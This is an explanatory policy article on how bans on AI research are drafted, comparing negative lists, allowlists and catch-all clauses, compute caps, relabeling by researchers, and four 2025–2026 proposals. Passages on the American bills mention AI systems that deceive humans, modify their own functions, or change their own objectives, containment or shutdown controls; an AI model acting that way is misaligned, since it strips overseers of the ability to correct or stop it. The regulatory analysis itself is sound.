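# Negative lists, allowlists and catch-all clauses in bans on AI research

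## Why a ban on AI research needs a boundary, and three ways to draw it

A ban on AI research is a legal rule that forbids some kinds of scientific or engineering work on artificial intelligence, rather than the sale or use of finished AI products. Such bans appear mostly in proposals to stop, for years or decades, the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. One of these proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model and prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer.

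AI research has no natural boundary. It overlaps with statistics, chip design, data management and ordinary programming, and a technique from any of these fields may turn out to be useful in the others. A limit on computing power can be set as a number, but a ban on research has to be defined in words. Whoever drafts the ban, whether as a treaty or as one of the AI bills of 2026, has to specify where the forbidden research ends.

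### Why a cap on computing power loosens

Developers train an AI model by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data on specialised chips. The model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations this takes, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Compute is practical to regulate because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Their draft requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones.

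According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress at the frontier depends on algorithms and data as well as compute. Algorithms here are the methods used to train and run a model, and better ones reach the same capability with fewer operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, outperforms the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. A cap on the number of operations does not prevent such gains.

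Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a rate they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Over three years, that is a 27-fold fall. A developer who uses the full 10²⁴ operations allowed by the cap after three years gets a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. To hold capability at its original level, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² operations.

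The slip also matters for enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, the largest cluster their draft leaves unmonitored. A run at the full cap would occupy that cluster for about a hundred weeks. After three years of threefold yearly gains, the same capability would take less than four weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the threefold gains, that would cut the price of a given capability nearly sixtyfold over the same three years.

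A newer estimate doubles the yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It models capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much a model gains from more compute when the recipe stays the same, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ by a factor of 216 after three years to keep restricting the same capability. The new cap would be about 4.6 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the draft treaty requires any approval, and the unmonitored cluster could do that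 much training in little more than three days.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families. Estimates from the separate families range from no gain to fiftyfold a year. Two personal estimates are higher than sixfold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, the writer's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about twentyfold.

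A stronger reason to doubt these estimates than their wide intervals is that they come from years in which the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and a cap would end that growth. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little or even hurt in small runs but become more useful as runs get larger. The Epoch AI piece reports measurements of this effect for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Under a cap, part of the expected gain might therefore never appear. Yet the same experiments, extrapolated a long way up to 10²³ operations, still imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year, enough to loosen a cap elevenfold in three years.

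Existing thresholds already show the problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some frontier models, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish concluded that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ on its own can miss capable models (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026, in Chinese). Anthropic had backed that figure as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

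Lawmakers could keep lowering the cap every year, but eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, or should want to. A falling cap is also a poor defence against sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer alone cut the necessary operations about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. An approach outside deep learning, the present method of training large artificial neural networks, might need far less compute still, and regulators might get little warning.

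For these reasons, some authors want to restrict research as well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that research limits would not be enough by themselves, since AI also advances through compute and data. Both papers leave open which research the law should forbid. Even softer schemes raise the same question. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies disclose how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable, which also requires separating "capabilities research" from the rest.

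Supporters of a halt want to pause AI research and development because they expect making superintelligence safe to take many years (e.g. Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Opponents, including Anthropic's chief executive, reject any stop or pause in AI development, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

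### Three designs and their defaults

No drafter can name every future project, so the most important part of a research ban is its default, which either permits or forbids work that the ban doesn't list.

A negative list forbids the listed activities and permits everything else. An invented clause might read:

> No person shall conduct research on new optimisers for language models, or on methods for training one model across several data centres.

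Under a negative list, which names the prohibited research, a researcher whose project is not listed may proceed without asking anyone. If the project proves dangerous, the regulator has to amend the list, and by then the result may be public.

An allowlist turns the default round. It permits the listed activities and forbids everything else within a defined field:

> No person shall conduct artificial intelligence research except research on medical imaging, weather forecasting or the detection of faults in existing models.

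Here a new idea starts out forbidden, however harmless, until the regulator adds it.

A catch-all clause reaches unlisted activities through their purpose, their effect or their user. Drafters can attach one to a negative list:

> No person shall conduct any other research that the person knows, or has reason to know, is likely to reduce the computation needed to train a general-purpose AI system.

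Under a catch-all clause, unlisted work is lawful unless it has the forbidden tendency and the researcher knows, or has reason to know, that it does. Export-control law uses the same kind of clause for goods that appear on no control list. The words "knows, or has reason to know" set the knowledge standard, which is what a person must know before the rule binds them. A small change to those words can change whether a great many projects are banned.

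All three designs also need a scope term, which defines the field the rule governs. In the second clause it is "artificial intelligence research". The scope term matters most in an allowlist, where it determines how much work is prohibited by default. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude plainly safe systems such as spellcheckers. But they also warn that a narrower ban, covering only machine learning (methods in which systems learn from data), might encourage researchers to seek a route to superintelligence outside the definition.

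Even the word "algorithm" is risky in a negative list, because a list that mentioned only algorithms would leave work on training data lawful. The Epoch AI piece suggests that better training data, much of it filtered or machine-made, might account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

### Relabeling and the two errors

Relabeling means describing, redesigning or dividing research so that it falls outside a ban but produces the same result. Suppose the negative list above is in force and a laboratory has an idea for an optimiser that would halve the compute needed to train a language model. Its staff could describe the project as numerical analysis and publish a general method for solving large systems of equations, without mentioning language models. They could redesign it by developing the optimiser on models of protein sequences and leaving others to notice that it works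 on text. Or they could divide it between a mathematician who proves the theorem and a programmer elsewhere who writes fast code for it, so that neither appears to be researching optimisers.

People can do this kind of work in good faith. The mathematician may care only about the theorem, and the protein researchers may never have thought about text. A rule based only on how people describe their work will treat them the same as someone deliberately evading the ban.

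Inspectors could not rely on chip use to detect the research. Scher reports an earlier finding by Barnett that around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more compute and is easier to detect. At the early stage, an inspector may have little to go on except the researcher's own description, so the ban has to rely mostly on its wording.

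A badly placed boundary can miss dangerous work, as the invented negative list would miss the protein project. It can also catch harmless work. The invented allowlist would forbid a study of translation between two minor languages because nobody thought to include translation. The two errors do different kinds of harm. A missed discovery, once published, lowers the compute that everyone needs, and no regulator can recall it. Wrongly forbidding a project loses whatever good it would have done, and the number of people affected grows quickly as the scope term widens. Scher and colleagues count some 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, about 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences, and millions or tens of millions with at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

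A negative list risks permitting dangerous work that it doesn't mention, while an allowlist risks banning harmless work that it doesn't mention. A catch-all clause could avoid both problems because it covers work according to its danger, but only if somebody can judge that danger in time. Practitioners whom Scher cites say that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Davidson's scale-dependent methods, by contrast, look useless until someone tries them in a large run. A researcher starting a project may therefore not know whether the clause covers it, and an official reading the proposal may not know either.

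The choice of design depends on which one best resists relabeling and on who has to deal with the uncertainty about unforeseen work. It could fall to the regulator, who would have to anticipate such work when writing the list, or to the researcher, who would have to decide before starting whether the law forbids it.

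## How the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 draw the boundary

Four recent proposals would write a halt to the most advanced AI into law: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a British bill and two American bills. None uses a single design. The treaty combines a negative list, an allowlist and a catch-all clause, the British bill attaches a list to a catch-all clause, and the American bills regulate AI systems and affect research mostly as a by-product.

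### A draft treaty with all three designs

Article VIII of the proposal by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI". It lists four categories of such research and exempts work on AI for a particular use. It divides restricted research into "controlled" research, which officials would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would forbid.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that endangers verification of the treaty as well as research that brings superintelligence closer. For example, a method for training one model across hundreds of small, scattered clusters might not make any model more capable, but it would let developers train without the large concentrations of chips that inspectors look for.

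The reach of Article VIII depends on whether the word "includes" introduces the four categories as examples or as limits. Suppose a laboratory presents a new optimiser as a general method for solving equations. If the categories are only examples, the general test applies on its own, so the article works as a catch-all clause and covers the optimiser under any name if the work would materially advance AI toward superintelligence. If the categories are limits, the article is a negative list, and the laboratory can avoid it by keeping the project outside all four.

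The wording better supports reading the listed items as examples. Drafters normally write "means" when a definition is complete and "includes" when it is not, and if the list were closed, the general test would do little except narrow it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in light of its purpose. The purpose here is to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early by any route.

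The article can also be read as restricting only the four categories of research it lists. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as "narrowly targeted" and expect them to start with certain research related to machine learning and perhaps expand later. Expansion would be unnecessary if the general test already covered everything that mattered. States would also have to enforce the article through their own criminal laws, and many courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a researcher convicted for work outside all four categories would have reasonable grounds for appeal. The drafters could settle the question by adding either "including but not limited to" or "means only".

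The exception for application-specific work raises a similar difficulty. A team may develop an optimiser for protein models that works just as well on text. If the exception overrides the general test, the work is allowed and anyone can copy the method. If the general test takes priority, the exception gives the team little protection, because the team must still judge how widely its method might apply.

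Article IV sets a stricter rule for training runs above 10²² operations, which may use only techniques on a whitelist, or allowlist. A developer planning a run of 10²³ operations, a tenth of the treaty's ceiling, would still have to redesign it if the training method were not on the list.

This allowlist is much narrower than one for all "AI research" because it applies only to runs above 10²² operations, so nobody has to decide whether a statistician is doing AI research. Relabeling is also harder than under a list of banned methods, because the developer has to show that a method is on the allowlist. A developer could still try to pass off a new method as a small variation on a permitted one. The larger gap is below the threshold, where researchers can test many new ideas and only Article VIII restricts them.

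Article III lets the director change the boundaries immediately, for thirty days. The director can use this power to restrict further work on a dangerous method that might otherwise spread while officials complete an ordinary amendment. The power also creates a risk for researchers, because a project that was lawful when it began could become unlawful overnight.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues want the treaty to adapt quickly, so they would give few parties a say in changing it. They propose pressuring states with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting projects to build artificial superintelligence. No state has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

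### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British proposal comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* dates from May 2026, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September. According to the draft, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, and a British ban is meant as a first step toward an international agreement. The government has refused to support the bill, and bills from individual members seldom become law without government help.

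Section 3 of the May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not depend on human-level intelligence, so a narrow hacking system that could disable these bodies might qualify. A model that outperformed people at most tasks would not qualify if it posed no threat to them.

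Researchers cannot check a project against that definition while the system is still an idea. The draft therefore also regulates what it calls precursors:

- Precursor resources are measurable inputs to AI development. Ministers would have to put compute on this list, and the suppliers they designate would have to record who receives it and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- Precursor skills are abilities of an AI system that suggest it is getting close to ASI. The draft names four, which are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology.
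- Precursor accelerants are scientific or technological objectives that would make ASI significantly more likely or more feasible.

Section 14 comes closest to banning a line of research. It makes it an offence to engage intentionally in work that fits the description of an accelerant. The accelerants form a negative list with one compulsory entry, automated AI research and development. The entry covers efforts to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy" and gives six groups of examples, from generating hypotheses to designing AI chips. Ministers could add further accelerants with Parliament's approval.

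Because the list names objectives rather than techniques, a team cannot escape it by switching to another algorithm with the same aim. Under section 14, ministers may list an objective only if they could reasonably expect it to bring ASI significantly closer. A catch-all clause would apply that kind of test directly to researchers, whereas a researcher who pursues a dangerous but unlisted objective commits no offence under section 14.

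Section 7 is much wider. It forbids people to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of ...", or to recklessly disregard the risk of doing so. Such activities "include, but are not limited to", work on accelerants and work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. This wording makes the two items examples within a catch-all clause, so ControlAI avoids the doubt about "includes" in the treaty.

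Much ordinary research on algorithms would fall under the part of section 7 that covers unlisted research. Neither list in the draft mentions finding ways to train models with less compute, even though this makes a cap on compute less effective. People who do this work are not automating research, and may not be working on any of the four skills. A prosecutor would have to prove that they designed their work to facilitate ASI, or that they recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that it would.

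The draft rules out some of the excuses that relabeling would provide. Someone charged with intentionally facilitating ASI cannot defend themselves by citing the benefits they hoped for, a voluntary safety code, or the fact that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A laboratory could not defend its optimiser merely by pointing to the protein study it came from. But the prosecution would still have to prove what the laboratory designed the optimiser to do, and well-kept records of the protein study would make that harder.

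To decide whether the accused was reckless, the court would compare them with a reasonable person who has the same knowledge, expertise and resources, so a specialist would have to foresee more than a student. The court would also presume a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or has a material connection with one. Ministers would prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering training data. A developer who neglected a relevant precaution would count as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

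Under the draft's definition of automated research, an AI system acts with material autonomy only if no person has specified or approved its objectives, agenda, designs or methods before each material stage. A company could have an employee click "approve" before every stage and argue that the system was not autonomous. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its definition of precursor skills, but it has no such wording for accelerants. A court might apply the same rule to accelerants, but repeating the phrase would be safer.

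The draft could also cover work that few people would call superintelligence research. A security company might train an agent to break into networks by itself, so that clients could find their weaknesses before criminals did. The company would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, which section 7 treats as facilitating ASI, and its good intentions would be no defence. The draft has no exemption for universities, safety research or small models. Ministers would have to keep the precautions they prescribe proportionate to the risk, but that duty does not narrow section 7.

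An individual convicted under section 7 or section 14 could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and further fines for each day the offence continued. The court would have to order the forfeiture of the relevant models, code and research records, and normally their destruction.

Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in work that "would or might" contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The word "might" makes this defence hard to use for anyone who had noticed that the law was unclear. Ministers would have six months after the bill became law to set up a partial safe harbour for people who report accidental results and had taken prescribed measures to avoid an offence.

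Ministers could also act before any list changed. If a precursor skill in a developer's system reached or approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, they could issue an emergency direction stopping even lawful work for up to six months, and they could renew it. A direction would bind only the person who receives it, whereas the treaty's thirty-day power would change the rule for everyone. A direction is therefore better suited to stopping one dangerous project than a technique that many groups already use.

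The May text still needed some corrections. For instance, its penalty for neglecting precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) deals with ministers' reviews of their own risk assessments.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled its text on 23 September. The bill's permanent ban applies to a type of AI system. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

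The sponsors seem to have narrowed the cognitive definition before they released the text. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also uses "exceeds" and doesn't mention matching. A system that only matched people across the board would have met the September 3 definition but not the later one, unless it could also disempower humanity. Developers could therefore go further before reaching the permanent ban.

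The early summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This makes it harder for a company to evade the ban by leaving out an easy final step in training a superintelligent model and calling the result something else. But "easily" is vague, and what counts as easy may change as methods improve. A modification that takes a large laboratory months may take a student an afternoon a few years later, even if the original model has not changed.

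A temporary pause supplements the ban. According to Stan, it would start at once, apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department. The pause's threshold is ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would forbid new runs of that size, but the American pause would not cover them.

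The bill also names warning signs, which its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar describes a ban on systems that display these characteristics, but Stan reports that the official summary lists self-modification as a sign to watch for. The difference matters greatly to developers because today's chatbots can already produce deceptive text. A ban on any system that can deceive humans could therefore reach far beyond superintelligence, while a duty to monitor for that ability would not.

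The bill is a negative list of systems, and none of these provisions forbids a line of research by name. A university group could look for more efficient training methods and publish them without coming near 10²⁵ operations. Its results would let developers train more capable systems below the American threshold, just as they would below the treaty's cap.

The closest thing to a catch-all is the penalty provision from Sanders and Casar, which would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", usually understood as forced dissolution. The provision could cover a company that split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold, but it is less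 clear that it would cover the university group, because the group has no restriction to get around.

The sponsors argue that an industry whose leaders admit they are losing control should not make its products more advanced. They cite a duty to pursue an international agreement in response to the objection that the United States should not pause without one. Casar points out that other industries do not get to set rules based on their own tolerance for risk. He also stresses that the bill would not pause all AI, and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

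The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna's proposal focuses on AI systems that modify themselves. According to a CNBC account of Khanna's summary, relayed in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning they make themselves better and then use the improvement to make themselves better again. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill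 to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also calls the ban temporary.

This is a short negative list of behaviours, and it overlaps with the automated research covered by the British draft. ControlAI spells out what such research involves and when a system counts as autonomous, whereas Khanna's summary relies on the phrase "recursively self-improve". Depending on how the full text defined that phrase, a model that writes part of its successor's code under an engineer's supervision might count as self-improving or as an ordinary programming tool. Like the British definition, a ban on changes that a model makes "on its own" would tempt companies to have a person sign off on them. Human researchers could still improve training methods.

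The default would be stricter for the largest developers. The new agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license their training and deployment, and have independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Licensing resembles an allowlist because developers need permission to proceed. But officials would decide case by case and would not need to publish a list of approved techniques, so a new method could go ahead as soon as they approved it. Licensing would again leave a gap for work done before a licensed training run or at an institution outside the agency's focus.

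The criminal penalties in Khanna's planned bill apply to conduct more than to research. Employees could face prosecution for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and so could anyone who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. In support of the bill, Khanna argues that AI poses a risk of extinction for civilisation and that Congress should listen to AI safety groups, including MIRI, as well as company executives. As of 29 September 2026, Khanna still planned to introduce the bill.

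### The proposals side by side

In the table, licensing appears next to the allowlist because both forbid work until someone approves it.

| Proposal | Negative list | Allowlist or licensing | Catch-all clause | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Article VIII, if its four categories are limits | Article IV: permitted techniques for runs above 10²² operations | Article VIII, if its four categories are examples | Application-specific work | Draft of November 2025; no state has adopted it |
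| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, May draft by ControlAI | Section 14: automated AI research, plus objectives that ministers add | None | Section 7: work designed to facilitate ASI, or reckless about the risk | None for types of research; a narrow defence for individuals | Introduced in September 2026 without government support |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Sanders and Casar | ASI systems; for now, systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Charters for advanced AI after the pause | Attempts to circumvent the ban or the pause | Systems below the threshold escape the pause, but not the ban on ASI | Unveiled on 23 September 2026 |
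| Human Control Over AI Act, as Stan reports it | Self-improving models and models that change their own controls | Licences to train and deploy models | None in the reported summary | Activities that the new agency approves | Planned as of 29 September 2026 |

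## Banning listed research areas

A negative list works by comparison. Drafters write an entry that describes a kind of research, and anyone planning a project compares it with the entry. If the project has every feature in the description, the law forbids it. If it lacks even one, and no other entry fits, the project is lawful. One half of the invented clause used earlier will serve as an example:

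> No person shall conduct research on methods for training one language model across several data centres.

A team that speeds up training inside a single building may continue because it uses only one data centre. A team that trains an image generator across ten sites may also continue because an image generator is not a language model. Even if the regulator later adds an entry for image generators, the entry would not apply to anything the team had already published, since most legal systems do not punish people for acts that were lawful at the time.

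Each feature named in an entry narrows what it bans. A drafter who adds "language" before "model" exempts image researchers, but also gives someone trying to evade the ban one more feature to change.

### Four kinds of relabeling

The simplest way for a laboratory to do exactly what the invented entry forbids is to rename its project "fault-tolerant fitting of sequence predictors over wide-area networks" and change nothing else. Good wording can stop this almost completely. If the law defines a language model as any system trained to predict or generate text, whatever its developers call it, anyone who reads the code can tell whether a system meets the definition.

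The laboratory could also change the technique and keep the result. If a more technical entry banned methods that compress the updates data centres exchange after each training step, the laboratory could let each site train alone for several hundred steps and then average the results. The sites would still produce one model and send little data over the network, without compressing anything. Drug regulators face the same problem when chemists slightly alter a banned molecule and keep its effect.

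Drafters can cover a changed technique by listing its result, as the original entry does, but only if they have foreseen that result. An entry for a very general result, such as any reduction in the computation needed for training, would work much like a catch-all clause.

AI researchers often change a technique without changing its result. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. Several are more efficient ways to do a mathematically equivalent calculation. A list of forbidden model designs would not cover these, because they leave the design unchanged.

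A different stated purpose is harder to deal with. A group of hospitals may want to train a language model on patients' notes that cannot legally leave the hospital that holds them. The method they need would also suit a laboratory with chips spread across several cities, and the laboratory can give the hospitals' reason as its own. The invented entry has no purpose test, so it bans the laboratory's project whatever reason the laboratory gives, but it also bans the hospitals' project. If the drafters add an exception for medical work, the laboratory will claim it. Wording can make the stated purpose irrelevant, but separating honest statements of purpose from dishonest ones takes evidence about the project.

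Finally, people can split a project into parts that are innocent on their own. For example, one group might study how to shrink the messages that computers send each other, another might work out how to keep a long calculation running when a machine drops out, and a third might prove when it is safe to average separately trained models. An engineer who read all three papers might be able to train a language model across data centres, even though none of the groups had done so.

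A drafter can require courts to treat coordinated parts as one project, which would catch a company that divided the job between departments or contractors. Wording helps least when three unrelated groups each do one part with no common plan. The requirement would not catch them, and banning each part separately would outlaw a good deal of networking research and statistics.

### The cost of delay

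Even a well-worded list is out of date as soon as someone invents a technique that belongs on it. If *r* such techniques appear each year and the regulator lists each one *d* years after it appears, the list is always missing the techniques from the last *d* years, which number *r* × *d* on average. This assumes that *r* and *d* stay steady and that the regulator eventually lists every technique.

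In a hypothetical example, if twelve techniques appear each year and states amend the list through an eighteen-month treaty cycle, 12 × 1.5 = 18 techniques are unlisted at any moment. If an official can instead use an emergency power to list each technique within thirty days, the number falls to 12 × 30/365, or about one.

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the director's emergency restriction lasts thirty days. If the ordinary amendment took eighteen months and nobody renewed the restriction, each technique would be lawful again for about seventeen months. With one new technique a month, about seventeen would be unlisted at any moment. To avoid this gap, an emergency listing has to last until the ordinary amendment is finished.

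The rate of invention could change a great deal. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. If they raised *r* tenfold, ten techniques would be unlisted even with a thirty-day delay, and 180 under the treaty cycle. But Scher also guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At 10%, the treaty cycle would leave about two techniques unlisted. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it is probably too optimistic for a negative list, because researchers can move to whatever the list leaves out.

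The count also gives every technique equal weight, although one advance as important as the transformer would matter more than eighteen small efficiency gains. Because *d* is measured from when a technique first appears, secrecy lengthens the delay by keeping the regulator from learning of the technique sooner.

### The American list of emerging technologies

The United States has tried to write a list of this kind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the Department of Commerce to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Export controls require a licence to send a listed item abroad or, in some cases, to share it with a foreigner inside the country. They do not forbid research, but the drafting problem is similar because officials had to describe branches of AI precisely enough to restrict them before anyone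 knew which would matter.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the main control list, began very broadly. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for public comment on fourteen categories of technology. The AI category alone had eleven areas, including deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing and natural language processing. Its examples included machine translation, scheduling and game playing. A ban on everything in the category would have covered most of the field.

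The Bureau wanted help in finding specific technologies within the categories and did not propose to control everything in them. It also said it did not want to extend its reach to "fundamental research", which is broadly research that scientists do in order to publish it. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, counted 246 responses from industry, universities and other experts. The public reaction was still negative, according to Cremean (2025) in *AI Export Controls*, and commenters wanted the government to name particular technologies instead of whole fields.

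In January 2020 the Bureau controlled one particular kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. Geospatial imagery means pictures of the Earth's surface, such as satellite photographs. To fall under the entry, software had to be "specially designed" to train a certain type of neural network to analyse such pictures, and it had to do all of the following:

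- give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation
- train the network to detect the object from those examples
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

On a plain reading, a developer could avoid the entry with a small redesign, by having users mark objects in a text file instead of a graphical interface. Yet the Internet Association (2020), a trade group, complained that the rule was still too broad because it covered widely available machine-learning applications with no connection to national security.

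The Bureau put the rule into effect on the day it was published and took public comments only afterwards. The listing was temporary. Such listings lapse after a year unless the Bureau extends them, which it may normally do twice, provided that the government has proposed the same control to an international body. In this case the body was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, including Russia, that agrees by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses.

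The slower process did not finish in time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the United States submitted its proposal within the first year, but the Wassenaar states did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The Bureau extended the listing twice. Its current table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date the software would drop off the list unless the Bureau renewed or reclassified it, and shows no later extension. The temporary control therefore seems to have run out. The pandemic was an unusual cause of delay, but three years is twice the treaty cycle assumed in the calculation above.

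Critics blamed the Commerce Department for the gap between the eleven areas of 2018 and the single software entry of 2020. Rafaelof, an analyst at a commission that advises Congress on China, wrote that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". The unfinished list also affected investment, because a listing would have obliged some foreign investors to report their deals to the government. American AI start-ups received just over $17 billion in foreign investment in 2019 and 2020, and a clear definition would probably have required investors to report some of it. Companies also had to plan contracts without knowing what the list would cover.

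The complaints continued for years. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Must Speed Up Foundational Tech Controls or Lose ECRA Authority* (2022), the Bureau had published dozens of controls on emerging technologies but none on foundational ones. The China analyst Derek Scissors called its conduct "infuriating". The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) accused the export-control bureaucracy of failing to control emerging technology until someone was already turning it into a weapon.

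In Law360's *Commerce Official Defends Slow Pace Of Tech Control Rules*, the Commerce Department's top export-control official denied any intentional delay and defended a deliberate approach that involved other countries. Kevin Wolf, who ran the controls from 2010 to 2017, defends the department in more detail in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021). He credits it with reaching agreement with other states on more than 35 new controls on emerging technologies. In his view, controls shared by many states take much longer but work better than controls the United States imposes alone, which are quick but usually fail in the end because buyers turn to foreign suppliers.

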